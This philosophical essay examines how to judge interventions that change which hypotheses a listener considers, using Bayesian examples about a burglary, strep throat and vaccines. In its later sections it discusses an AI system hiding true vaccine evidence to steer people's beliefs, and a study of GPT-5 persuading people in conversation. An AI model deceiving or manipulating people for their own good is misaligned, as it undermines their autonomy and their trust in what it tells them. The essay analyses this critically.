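The widest hypothesis space that theorists have defined precisely contains every hypothesis a computer program can express, so nobody has to decide whether technicians belong on the list. In Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, a program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler hypotheses start out more probable.

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, though, just as the length of a text depends on its language. Leike and Hutter (2015) say in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine is still an open question. They cite a theorem that switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, whatever the program has to produce. With enough data, the evidence outweighs this constant. For a predictable sequence of zeros and ones,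 the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. But if that program is 1,000 bits long, this guarantees nothing about the first 100 predictions.

A burglary provides very little data, so the choice of machine can decide whether the colleague's remark passes. Suppose one machine gives the benchmark of 30%, 20% and 50%. On another machine, the technician's guilt takes three more bits to express, and everything else takes the same number. His weight is then eight times smaller, the benchmark probability that he did it falls from 50% to 11%, and the remark fails.

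One proposal is to allow only machines that some reference machine can imitate with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the reference machine. They also describe Müller's attempt to find a natural machine based on how easily machines imitate one another. It failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

Leike and Hutter's main results are about AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a prior of this kind to choose its actions. They construct a prior under which AIXI expects never to receive reward again if it departs from a given course of action. AIXI then keeps to that course as long as it expects a little reward from it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the prior. An investigator whose prior made her afraid to interview technicians would have the same problem. Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, but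 they have no definition of a natural one.

### Choosing the list by hand

Researchers who build Bayesian models usually avoid these difficulties by writing down a short list of hypotheses. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus criticise one such list, from a study of 15-month-old babies by Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz. An experimenter took three blue balls out of a box, showed that each squeaked, and handed the baby a yellow ball that didn't squeak. 80% of the babies squeezed the yellow ball when three quarters of the balls in the box were blue, but only 33% did when three quarters were yellow.

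In the published model, the babies consider two hypotheses about colour (all balls squeak, or only blue ones do) and two about the experimenter (she picks from all the balls, or only from those that squeak). All four have a prior of one half. If the box holds many balls and a share b of them are blue, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the yellow ball squeaks as

2b³ / (3b³ + 1)

This is 37% for the mostly blue box and 3% for the mostly yellow one, which fits the babies' behaviour. But perhaps the experimenter likes blue balls and picks only those. If we add this as a third way of choosing and make all three equally likely, the formula becomes (2b³ + 1)/(3b³ + 3). The probabilities are then 43% and 34%, so the difference between the boxes falls from 34 percentage points to nine.

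Davis and Marcus (2014) call the model's hypothesis space "entirely arbitrary" in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*. They find 43 logically distinct possibilities that a baby might consider and more than 7,560 reasonable models that could be built from them. They see no principled reason why a baby would find the omitted possibilities less likely, let alone impossible.

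Their complaint is about models of how people think, but it applies at least as strongly to a benchmark. A modeller who leaves out a hypothesis may notice that the model doesn't fit the data. If a benchmark leaves out the technician, it scores the colleague's remark as a failure, and nothing warns the designer of the omission.

A less arbitrary list might contain only the hypotheses that somebody has seriously proposed. The philosopher of science Abner Shimony held that any such hypothesis should have a high enough prior for evidence to establish it. He concedes in *Vindication* that a precise definition of "seriously proposed" would be arbitrary, while having no definition would leave too much to personal judgment. As a rough guide, he counts a proposal as serious if it comes out of circumstances that have led to good guesses in the past.

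This standard includes a technician suggested by an experienced colleague in the hypothesis space, but not a name that a drunk shouts through the window. But the technician is a serious proposal because the colleague suggested it, so an experienced speaker could add to the benchmark just by speaking. It would be safer to ask whether ordinary police work, such as checking who knew the alarm code, would have produced the technician's name without the colleague's suggestion.

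### Leaving room for somebody else

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. In a discussion that *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces, the statistician Lindley said that a posterior only compares the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and that if somebody suggests a brilliant new one, "of course we bring it in". Bartlett, another statistician, replied that this would be inconsistent, because the hypothesis's prior would be zero one day and something else the next.

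The usual way to avoid the inconsistency is to reserve some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. Shimony's account of scientific inference includes one, but the statistician Leonard Savage had already proposed the idea, as de Heide (2021) points out in *Bayesian learning*. A catch-all leaves room for what philosophers call awareness growth, which is coming to consider a new possibility. Suppose the investigator had started with 45% for the curator, 30% for the guard and 25% for somebody else. When she hears about the technician, she might give him 15% and leave 10% for everyone she still hasn't thought of. Her probabilities for the curator and the guard stay the same.

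The reserve matters most when she starts ruling people out. If the curator has a perfect alibi, an investigator with no catch-all becomes certain that the guard did it. With the catch-all, the guard's probability rises only to 30/55, or about 55%. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* uses a catch-all to model this kind of reasoning in science, where researchers reject theories until one remains.

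The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists are often in the investigator's position. They have repeatedly accepted a successful theory without thinking of the one that later replaced it, although they could in principle have thought of it. He concludes that today's fundamental theories may also have unconceived alternatives. If he is right, even a benchmark that contains every hypothesis anyone has thought of may leave out the true one.

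His argument also suggests how much probability to reserve for the catch-all. If the thief turned out to be somebody unexpected in a quarter of the investigator's earlier cases, 25% is sensible. The economists Grant and Quiggin similarly base the catch-all's probability on a person's past experience of overlooking possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who form beliefs about how likely they are to discover something they can't yet imagine. In practice people probably reserve too little, like the participants who put too few cases under "all other problems" when a fault tree was missing branches.

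It is much harder to say how well a catch-all explains the evidence. A muddy boot print is likely if "somebody else" means the gardener and unlikely if it means the museum's director, so the investigator can't tell whether the print should raise or lower the catch-all's probability. De Heide discusses a version that represents the catch-all's likelihood by a symbol with no value, and finds the symbol's meaning unclear. A simpler version drops the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the current list. A new suspect then gets probability p, and everyone else's probability is multiplied by 1 − p. This is how the investigator got from 60% to 45% and from 40% to 30%.

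A persistent speaker can exploit that rule. If he names ten new suspects one after another and she gives each 25% on arrival, the curator's probability of guilt drops from 60% to about 3% without any evidence of innocence. De Heide shows that a reasoner who gives probability to new hypotheses this way may never settle on the true one, even after it is on the list, because new hypotheses that fit the past data too closely can keep arriving.

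She solves this by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and giving them no more credit for fitting the old evidence than the existing list earned as a whole. A story made up to explain the boot print then gains nothing from explaining it. This stops the persistent speaker, but it seems too strict for a burglary, where most of the evidence has usually been collected before anyone thinks of the right suspect.

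Some philosophers doubt that a catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that to understand "none of the above", a person seems to need some idea of the full set of possibilities, which she can't have if she is unable to describe some of them. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends catch-alls on the grounds that awareness growth consists in learning to make finer distinctions, which ordinary Bayesianism can represent.

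Steele and Stefánsson accept that an observer who knows more could define the catch-all, but they want to model the person's own point of view. This part of their objection matters less here, because judging the colleague's remark requires an observer's point of view. However, the observer still has to choose a hypothesis space and may also have overlooked the real thief.

### Keeping the old ratios

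The curator was one and a half times as likely as the guard before the investigator heard about the technician, and he still is afterwards. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, made this into a general rule. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities that a person already considered, then

P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P is her probability before she becomes aware of something new and P₊ her probability afterwards.

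This rule doesn't determine how much probability the new suspect should get. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, describe this as a key feature of the model and propose an extra assumption to narrow down the answer. The investigator's 45%, 30% and 25% satisfy the rule, but so do the benchmark's 30%, 20% and 50%, and so would 6%, 4% and 90%. Whether the colleague's remark passes depends on the new suspect's probability, which the rule leaves open.

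People seem to keep the old ratios in simple cases. In the experiments in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), participants did not systematically depart from them when the changed situation still contained elements of the old one. But when a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually replaced their old model with a very different one.

They may have been right to do so, because a new possibility can change how well the old ones explain the evidence. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees her partner enter her best friend's house on an evening when he said he had to work. She concludes they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests they might be planning a surprise party for her birthday.

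Suppose she started with 10% for an affair and 90% for an ordinary friendship. A secret visit has a 50% chance if they are having an affair, and she can think of so few innocent reasons for one that she puts its chance at 1% if they are just friends. Bayes' rule then puts the probability of an affair at 85%. Once she thinks of the party, she raises the 1% to 5%, and the probability of an affair drops to 53%. An affair goes from between five and six times as likely as friendship to only slightly more likely. If she had kept the old ratio, the reminder would have done little to improve her estimate.

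A speaker's motives can also affect the ratios. If the curator brings up the technician, the investigator may wonder why he is so keen to find another suspect, and begin to suspect him more than the guard. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses this problem when one party can choose which possibilities to reveal to the other. It keeps the old ratios only among possibilities that the newly informed party can't rule out.

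### Two cases with the same form

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives two examples suggesting that we probably can't list the conditions under which people should keep the old ratios.

In one, a guest hears singing from the shower in a flat where Bob lives with his landlord. She gives each of them 50%. Bob is a tenant, so she also gives 50% to the singer's being a tenant. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin and thinks that the tails side always shows a lion. She learns that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. If each newcomer gets 20%, the sensible results are:

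| | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 50% | 50% | Not considered |
| Singer, after | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Coin, after | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The guest should keep the ratio between the landlord's probability and Bob's, so the probability that a tenant is singing rises to 60%. The person with the coin should instead keep the ratio between heads and tails, because a new picture doesn't make tails more likely. The two cases had the same form and numbers before the new possibility came up, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can give the right result in both.

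These examples show another way a true reminder can fail the posterior criterion. If someone hears about Stonehenge and takes equal amounts of probability from heads and the lion, her probability for heads falls from the benchmark of 50% to 40%.

Mahtani argues that the cases differ in the attitudes people already have towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. A guest visiting the flat for the first time would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who has often stayed there would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so the difference in surprise must come from something else in their minds, perhaps a probability they had all along.

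In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to the same examples by dividing awareness growth into two stages. People first revise which possibilities they recognise and then extend their beliefs to the new ones. He thinks we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. In the coin example, the first stage would presumably include recognising that Stonehenge is a kind of tails.

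Mahtani's account is more useful for the posterior criterion because it lets us base the benchmark on the investigator's own attitudes. If the investigator would be only mildly surprised to learn that the technician did it, that supports a fairly high r. We could even ask investigators in similar cases how surprised they would be, though the question would make them think of the technician. Mahtani doesn't claim that people have such attitudes towards radically new concepts.

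### When a verdict is possible

Often we don't need to settle on a single hypothesis space. The colleague's remark passes on every reasonable benchmark if they all give the technician more than 12.5%, and fails on every one if none does. An investigator with unlimited time would consider the curator's secret twin, but no sensible prior gives the twin anything close to 12.5%. A speaker who got her to take the twin that seriously would fail whether or not the benchmark included him.

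Records of past cases can also help. For the squared error, the test p < 2r still applies if r is an average over many cases and the investigator gives the newcomer the same p each time. Suppose her colleague has mentioned alarm technicians in 100 burglaries that the police later solved, and she gave the technician 25% each time. His habit of mentioning them passes if technicians were guilty in 30 of those cases, since 25% is less than 60%, but fails if they were guilty in five, since 25% is more than 10%. But the police may be less likely to solve a burglary if nobody thinks of the thief, so solved cases probably understate how often the thief is someone unexpected.

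It is also debatable whether she assigned any probability to the technician before the remark. The first table counts her probability as zero, but failing to think of someone is different from ruling him out. We can avoid this question by scoring only her probability for the curator, which was definitely 60% before the remark and 45% after. If her ratio between the old suspects is right, this gives the same condition as before.

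The criterion is inconclusive when reasonable benchmarks disagree and there are no records to decide between them. This is most likely when the new possibility depends on a new concept. Steele and Stefánsson mention nineteenth-century physicists, who had never considered special relativity. When Einstein introduced it, they changed their minds about whether a moving observer would measure the same speed of light. We can now add the theory to the benchmark's hypothesis space and exclude all later evidence. But we would also have to choose a prior for it, which is hard to do fairly when we know how well the theory turned out.

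In the museum case, we may still be able to judge the colleague's remark on a narrower question. Suppose the investigator only has time to interview one of her original suspects today and wants to know which of them is more likely to be guilty. She still thinks the curator is one and a half times as likely as the guard, just as she did before the remark. The remark therefore neither helped nor harmed her in that decision, whatever probability the technician deserves.

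## One reminder to two listeners with different priors

People who consider the same possibilities may still disagree about how likely each one was to begin with. Suppose Anna and Beth each have a sore throat and a fever but no cough, and wonder whether the cause is strep throat, which is bacterial, or a virus. Their symptoms are four times as likely with strep as with a virus. Anna's prior for strep is 10%, because she thinks one sore throat in ten is strep. Beth's is 50%.

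Each listener thinks of a few people who had the same symptoms, without working through Bayes' rule, and ends up at 50%. A nurse who mentions strep to everybody with a sore throat then mentions it to them, and both go up to 60%.

The benchmarks are easiest to calculate with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The symptoms multiply the odds of strep by four. Anna's odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a probability of 31% (4/13). Beth's odds rise from 1 to 4, which is a probability of 80%.

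| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 50% |
| Benchmark posterior | 31% | 80% |
| Distance before the reminder (at 50%) | 19 points | 30 points |
| Distance after the reminder (at 60%) | 29 points | 20 points |

The reminder fails for Anna and passes for Beth, although it had the same effect on both.

The reminder passes whenever the benchmark is above 55%, the midpoint between 50% and 60%. With these symptoms, that requires a prior above about 23%, so we only need to know whether a listener's prior is above or below that. Stronger evidence makes the prior matter less. If another, independent symptom also favoured strep four to one, the benchmarks would be 64% and 94%, and the reminder would pass for both women.

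The nurse may also speak to a whole waiting room. If half the patients share Anna's prior and half share Beth's, the nurse's remark lowers the expected squared error from 0.0635 to 0.0627, so it barely passes. If more than about 51% share Anna's prior, it fails.

### Whose prior to use

It is natural to start with the listener's own prior. A reminder that brings Beth closer to 80% helps her reach the conclusion that follows from what she already believes, regardless of what anyone else thinks about strep. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions similarly leave people to assess information for themselves.

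However, using the listener's own prior can protect a prejudice. Suppose a landlord's prior is that half of all tenants from a certain country will default on their rent, when only 10% do. One of these tenants pays late, which is four times as likely if he is going to default, and the landlord puts the chance of a default at 50%. If a neighbour reminds him of tenants from that country who defaulted, his estimate rises to 60%. If his sister instead reminds him of some who always paid, it falls to 40%. The landlord's own prior gives a benchmark of 80%, so the neighbour's reminder passes and the sister's fails. A prior of 10% gives a benchmark of about 31%, which reverses the results.

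A prior may be a poor summary of earlier evidence, so we can sometimes solve this problem by working out the prior from that evidence. Suppose the landlord has had 40 tenants from that country and four of them defaulted. A reasoner who began by treating every default rate as equally likely would now expect 12% (5/42) to default. The late payment raises this to 35%, so the sister passes. But suppose the landlord's initial belief was as strong as if he had already seen 20 defaulters and 20 reliable tenants. A perfect reasoner who started with that belief would expect 30% to default after the same experience, and the late payment would raise this to 63%, so the neighbour would pass again.

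Recorded base rates would settle the landlord's case, and anybody can check them. But they are evidence, and the benchmark otherwise excludes evidence the listener hasn't seen. Somebody also has to decide which records apply. Suppose strep causes 10% of sore throats in adults generally but 30% in parents of young children. If Anna has young children, the reminder fails with the 10% base rate but passes with the 30% one, which gives a benchmark of 63%.

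Experts may know which records apply, but their estimates can be too high. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports a survey of 553 primary care practitioners, who overestimated the probability of disease both before and after a test. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found the same among 414 doctors in Istanbul, in all six of its scenarios. The largest overestimate was for cervical cancer before any test, the kind of estimate that would serve as an expert's prior. With priors like these, too many alarming reminders would pass and too many reassuring ones would fail. The surveys asked about one named disease at a time, so the doctors may have made the same kind of sampling errors as the listeners whose judgments their estimates would help us assess.

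If the benchmark uses the speaker's prior, he can try to follow the rule because he knows that prior when he speaks. But a pharmacist who sincerely believes that half of all sore throats are strep would then pass when he alarms Anna. If his belief rests on evidence that she lacks, the benchmark's model of the speaker already accounts for what his remark reveals, and using his prior as well would count that evidence twice.

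If we judge a reminder by a prior other than the listener's own, whoever chooses that prior has power over the verdict. A health service that wanted fewer appointments could set the prior for strep at 10% and call the nurse's reminder manipulation, while a company that sells antibiotics could set it at 50% and call the same reminder help. Making them publish the prior before anyone tested a reminder would stop them from adjusting it afterwards to get the result they wanted, but they would still be deciding what Beth ought to have believed.

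### Uniqueness and permissivism

Philosophers disagree about whether the same evidence can justify different conclusions. According to Richard Feldman's uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence justifies at most one of a set of competing propositions. Permissivists think rational people can sometimes draw different conclusions from the same evidence. They often point to jurors, who can hear the same trial and disagree without any of them seeming unreasonable.

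The version of permissivism that matters most for the posterior criterion is credal permissivism, which Jackson and LaFore define in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* as the view that, for some body of evidence, a person can rationally give a proposition more than one probability. If this view is false and Anna and Beth have the same evidence, at most one of 31% and 80% is rational. But their evidence probably differs, because "evidence" in this debate includes everything they have ever learned about sore throats. So even if credal permissivism is false, it doesn't follow that one of them has made a mistake.

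It also doesn't determine which prior is right. Even someone sure that a single rational prior exists needs a way to calculate it, and attempts to find a natural universal prior have not succeeded.

Credal permissivism doesn't imply that every prior is acceptable either. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* separates it from the stronger view that the same evidence can permit one person to believe a hypothesis and another to believe its opposite. It describes the credal view as extremely popular and rejects the stronger one. Whether Anna and Beth hold opposite beliefs depends on how much probability belief requires. If it requires at least two thirds, Anna's 69% for a virus lets her believe she doesn't have strep, while Beth's 80% lets her believe she does. If it requires 75%, Anna's probability is too low for her to believe either. A philosopher could accept credal permissivism and still think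 that 31% and 80% for strep are too far apart for both to be reasonable.

Jackson and LaFore also ask whether permissivism is about one person or several. If each person has only one rational prior, though it may differ from other people's, the benchmark should use the listener's own. If one person could rationally hold any of several priors, even Beth alone has a range of benchmarks.

A common objection to permissivism is that it lets arbitrary influences determine what people believe. *Plausible Permissivism* replies that this and the other main arguments for uniqueness either misunderstand permissivism or assume what they are meant to prove. Even if that is right, arbitrary influences remain a problem for the posterior criterion, because a speaker may be one of them. Suppose a newspaper spends a year printing true but unrepresentative stories about strep and raises Beth's prior from 10%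 to 50%. If we use her present prior, the newspaper's next alarming story passes the criterion. To judge the newspaper fairly, we have to treat the whole year of stories as one intervention and use her original prior of 10%.

### Improvement under every reasonable prior

We could also use a set of reasonable priors instead of choosing one. A sampling intervention then passes if it brings the judgment closer to the benchmark under every prior in the set, and fails if it does so under none of them. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

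The closest published precedent comes from welfare economics. In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) ask how a planner can judge an arrangement when people disagree about the facts and she doesn't know who is right. They describe a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe's probability was 90% and Bob's was 10%. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 on a new pillow. By his own probability, each had an expected gain of $35. But together they were certain to lose $50, so the planner can call the bet wasteful without knowing what was in the pillow.

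In a second version, Bob thinks there is a 90% chance that the pillow is poisonous, in which case destroying it would benefit society by $100. By Bob's probabilities, the bet is worth $85 to society on average. If Joe still thinks there is a 90% chance that the filling is natural, the bet costs society $35 on average by Joe's probabilities. Brunnermeier and colleagues leave this case undecided. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out that their criterion can't rank all policies, because it ranks one policy above another only if the first is better under every plausible belief.

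Their argument doesn't fully apply to Anna and Beth. Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that people disagree because some of them have updated their beliefs badly, and they set aside disagreements that come from different priors. If Anna's and Beth's priors are both reasonable, perhaps neither woman has made a mistake. We can still use the same kind of test if we count every mixture of their beliefs as reasonable. The priors then range from 10% to 50%, and the benchmarks from 31% to 80%. Since the benchmark rises with the prior, we only need to check the two ends.

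| Judgment before and after | Under a prior of 10% | Under a prior of 50% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | Closer | Closer | Passes |
| 90% to 75% | Closer | Closer | Passes |
| 70% to 95% | Further away | Further away | Fails |
| 50% to 60% | Further away | Closer | Undecided |
| 10% to 60% | Further away | Closer | Undecided |

The last row shows that an intervention can start in the right direction under every prior and still be undecided because it goes too far.

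The every-prior version of the criterion has a serious gap. If a judgment is already between 31% and 80%, some prior in the set makes it exactly right, so no change to it can pass. Beth's judgment of 50% is 30 points too low by her own prior, but correcting it would still fail the criterion. This version is therefore more useful for detecting harm than for detecting help.

Someone also has to choose the set of priors. If it includes every prior between 0% and 100%, every intervention that changes the judgment is undecided. A speaker who expects to fail could ask to add a more extreme prior. But adding priors can only turn a pass or a fail into an undecided case, never a fail into a pass, so whoever chooses a set has less power than someone who chooses a single prior.

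How to treat undecided cases depends on which mistake is worse. If a needless appointment does little harm and an untreated infection can be dangerous, we might allow reminders about strep unless they fail under every prior. We might require reminders from a salesman who profits from fear to pass under every prior. A simpler solution may be for the nurse to tell Anna and Beth how common strep is among people like them, if she has good records.

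### What a judgment reveals about a prior

We can use the listener's own prior only if we can find out what it is. If Beth applied Bayes' rule perfectly, we could work backwards from her answer. An answer of 50% after four-to-one evidence would mean that her prior was 20%. But we supposed that her prior was 50% and that her answer came from a few remembered cases.

In *The Bayesian Sampler*, a person who samples N cases, S of which involve the event, answers

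(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where the hedge β is again the number of imaginary cases on each side. Suppose that N is eight and β is one. If four of the eight people who come to Beth's mind had strep, she says 50%. If the nurse's reminder brings one more case of strep to mind in place of a virus, she says 60%.

If the samples are independent draws from their posteriors, someone with Anna's prior gets exactly four cases of strep 14% of the time, and someone with Beth's prior 5% of the time. If the two priors are equally common, about a quarter of the people who say 50% have Beth's. A researcher who assumed they all had Anna's would therefore reach the wrong result about the nurse's reminder for about one in four of them.

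Averaging many answers removes the scatter but not the hedge. If A is the average answer of people with the same prior, and P is the posterior from which they draw their samples, then

P = ((N + 2β)A − β) / N

Average answers to simple questions don't reveal N and β separately, as *The Bayesian Sampler* explains. Suppose the average answer is 70% and a reminder raises it to 78%. Different values of N and β imply different priors, and sometimes different results:

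| N | β | Posterior implied by 70% | Prior implied | Result of the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.27 | 71% | 38% | Fails |
| 8 | 1 | 75% | 43% | Passes |
| 3 | 1 | 83% | 56% | Passes |

Both values of β are plausible. Using one imaginary case on each side means treating every probability as equally likely in advance, as Thomas Bayes suggested. The value 0.27 comes from how often people use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" in ordinary English.

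Extra questions can help us recover P. If people separately judge three possibilities, exactly one of which is true, the formula implies that their average answers will total 100% plus β/(N + 2β). A total of 110% would make this fraction 0.1, which is all we need. But totals can also exceed 100% for other reasons, such as people neglecting alternatives that the question doesn't name. In a later model, *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, the samples form a chain, so the starting point can affect the answer too.

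### Plausible hypotheses and easy ones

There is a deeper problem, which is that a hypothesis may seem likely to someone just because it comes to mind easily. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010), in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, analyse a person who first generates a few hypotheses and then applies Bayes' rule to those alone. Let p(h) be how plausible she finds hypothesis h in advance, and g(h) the chance that she thinks of it. They show that she behaves approximately like a reasoner who considers every hypothesis but whose prior is proportional to

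p(h) × g(h)

Suppose Beth actually finds strep no more plausible than Anna does, but has just watched a documentary about it, so it comes to mind nine times as easily as a virus. Her odds of 1/9 then become 1, and her behaviour suggests a prior of 50%. A researcher who used that figure would pass the nurse's reminder, although it fails if we use the 10% that Beth would give strep when comparing it directly with a virus. A speaker could even pass the test by first making a hypothesis easier to think of, which would raise the listener's apparent prior.

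Bonawitz and Griffiths tested whether generating and evaluating hypotheses are separate in practice. They asked 40 students to work out which blocks made others light up. The blocks had a hidden order of strength, and stronger ones lit weaker ones. Half the students first read about teachers who could predict the winners of a game by lining children up by height. The others first read the same story with shirt colour instead of height.

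| | Height story | Shirt story |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out the correct rule | 65% | 35% |
| Average rating of the correct rule when shown it (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 5.6 |

The height story seems to have helped students think of the rule without making it more convincing. If we treated the share of students who gave the rule as its posterior probability, we would conclude that its prior odds were about 3.4 times higher after the height story, but there was no such difference in the ratings. The evidence is limited, because the difference in how many students gave the rule was not quite significant (p = 0.058), and a study of 40 people could easily miss a small difference in ratings. However, students who read the height story also predicted the blocks' behaviour significantly better.

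This suggests measuring a listener's prior by showing her all the hypotheses and asking her to compare them, but the question is a sampling intervention, so it would change the judgment we want to assess. A researcher could instead ask Beth weeks before the nurse speaks to her, or ask similar people who never hear the reminder.

Another difficulty is that different combinations of prior and likelihood can produce the same answer. A perfect reasoner says 50% if her prior is 20% and she thinks the symptoms favour strep four to one, or if her prior is 50% and she thinks the symptoms aren't evidence either way. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* reaches a more optimistic conclusion than most earlier work. It shows that researchers can in principle recover the prior under broad conditions, but that they often need data from several levels of noise to do so reliably. Researchers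 might ask Beth about some patients with clear symptoms and others with vague ones, because her answers depend more on her prior when the symptoms are vaguer.

### Following beliefs during a conversation

Recent methods measure beliefs repeatedly instead of only before and after an intervention. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of the chatbot's messages.

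Moore and colleagues sorted 84 conversations by pattern. In 44 of them, people ended up only about four points closer to the chatbot's side on average. In the other 40, people moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back, and ended up 44 points closer. The result can therefore depend on when belief is measured. If the benchmark is 50% and someone goes from 20% to 85% and then back to 70%, the chatbot fails after its first message but passes at the end.

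Moore and colleagues also built simulated listeners. Each had a network of a few related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce people's attention span, that affected its belief in the main claim. A language model split each message into separate arguments and estimated which beliefs each one was relevant to. The simulation then moved those beliefs a little, or further if the style of argument suited that listener. A language model that rated how human the conversations seemed gave these listeners 81 out of 100, real people 80, and ordinary chatbots playing the listener 65. The new listeners matched individual people's final beliefs only slightly better than those chatbots did, with an average error of 0.143 instead of 0.145. Moore and colleagues treat that comparison as a pilot.

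A good simulation could help estimate what a listener would have thought without the speaker, but it can't provide the benchmark posterior, because it is supposed to copy people's mistakes. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that most of their claims are too subjective to have a correct answer. They add that asking people the same question repeatedly may change their behaviour.

Other systems infer what a person thinks from the conversation. The one in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) keeps a probability distribution over something it can't observe, such as how much a user cares about different features of a film, and asks the question it expects to be most informative. With a similar method, the nurse could choose the questions that best show whether a listener's prior is above or below 23%. She might learn more by asking Beth how many of the next ten people with a sore throat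 will have strep than by asking whether Beth has it. *BEDA* (2025) also estimates beliefs from dialogue, but over a fixed set of possible worlds, so it would miss a suspicion that its designers hadn't included.

Even with a perfect estimate of the prior, we would still need to know how strongly the evidence favours each hypothesis. *BayesBench* (2026) tracks how language models' beliefs change as evidence accumulates. In its medical cases, the evidence comes in ordinary language without stated likelihoods, so there is no exact posterior to compare the models' beliefs with. Most real conversations between patients and nurses have the same problem.

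An experimenter could avoid it by supplying the numbers. She could tell half the participants that strep causes 10% of sore throats and the other half that it causes 50%, and tell everyone that the symptoms favour strep four to one. The benchmarks would then be 31% and 80% for anyone who accepted those figures, and she could test the nurse's reminder on both groups.

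## Hiding true evidence to correct a mistaken judgment

A speaker may bring a listener's judgment closer to the benchmark by hiding true evidence from her, even when they agree on the prior and on how strong the evidence is. Tarsney gives the example of an AI system that conceals evidence about vaccine side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. If closeness to the benchmark is all that matters, it is hard to see what the system has done wrong.

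### A deleted report

Suppose a mother is deciding whether to have her daughter vaccinated and is 95% sure the vaccine is safe. The clinic's website has a true report of several children who had seizures soon after their injections. Some children have seizures anyway, so such a report has a 60% chance of appearing if the vaccine is safe and a 90% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the report should lower her probability that the vaccine is safe to 92.7% (0.57/0.615). But a health officer at the clinic correctly expects that she would think of little except the seizures and lower her probability to 60%. He deletes the report before she reads it, and she stays at 95%.

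The deletion leaves her estimate 2.3 points from the benchmark instead of 32.7. If every mother would react the same way, the deletion passes under the average, squared-error and person-by-person formulations. It also improves decisions if vaccination is worthwhile whenever the vaccine is more than 80% likely to be safe. In general, the deletion passes if the report would lower her estimate by more than twice as much as it should.

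These figures use a benchmark that includes the deleted report. The benchmark normally contains only the evidence the listener has, but then a manufacturer could delete a trial that showed its vaccine was dangerous, and the beliefs of customers who never saw the trial would match the benchmark perfectly. If the benchmark includes the evidence they would have had without the intervention, the manufacturer fails, but the officer still passes.

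He could also get the same result without deleting anything. If the mother read the report months ago and has half forgotten it, he can keep talking about healthy vaccinated children so that she doesn't think of the seizures. This is a pure sampling intervention, and the benchmark is 92.7% because she has seen the report.

### Beliefs the mother would endorse

Tarsney uses his example to argue against judging AI systems by whether people end up believing what the evidence supports. Such a standard would permit AI systems to deceive people for their own good, and might require it. Somebody would also have to decide which beliefs are justified, and when that is controversial, developers or regulators would in effect be building their own opinions into the system. Tarsney thinks paternalism is usually unnecessary when the justified belief is uncontroversial. He thinks we shouldn't accept paternalism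 from AI systems for the foreseeable future, though he takes no position on paternalism in general.

But Tarsney's own standard, based on what people would endorse given the public information and time to think, doesn't clearly rule out the officer's deletion either. Suppose the mother would settle on 90% after a week with all the public records on seizures. Her belief is five points from that figure if he deletes the report and 30 points away if he doesn't. A leaflet that left out the report for the same reason wouldn't count as deceptive, because it would keep her closer to a belief she would endorse. It would count as deceptive only if she would be below 77.5% after her week of research. The standard therefore stops the officer from leading her to a conclusion she would reject, but it lets him hide evidence to lead her to one she would accept.

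### Keeping quiet about misleading facts

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, objects to the method itself. He imagines a woman who argues for a strongly pro-choice view and keeps quiet about some true facts of fetal development, because she thinks they would mislead the man she is talking to. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it:

1. The speaker is trying to persuade the listener of a claim.
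2. She believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows a true fact that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves the fact out because it might mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

The last condition excludes lawyers and salespeople, whom everybody expects to be one-sided. Someone who runs out of time after giving her best arguments isn't guilty of it either.

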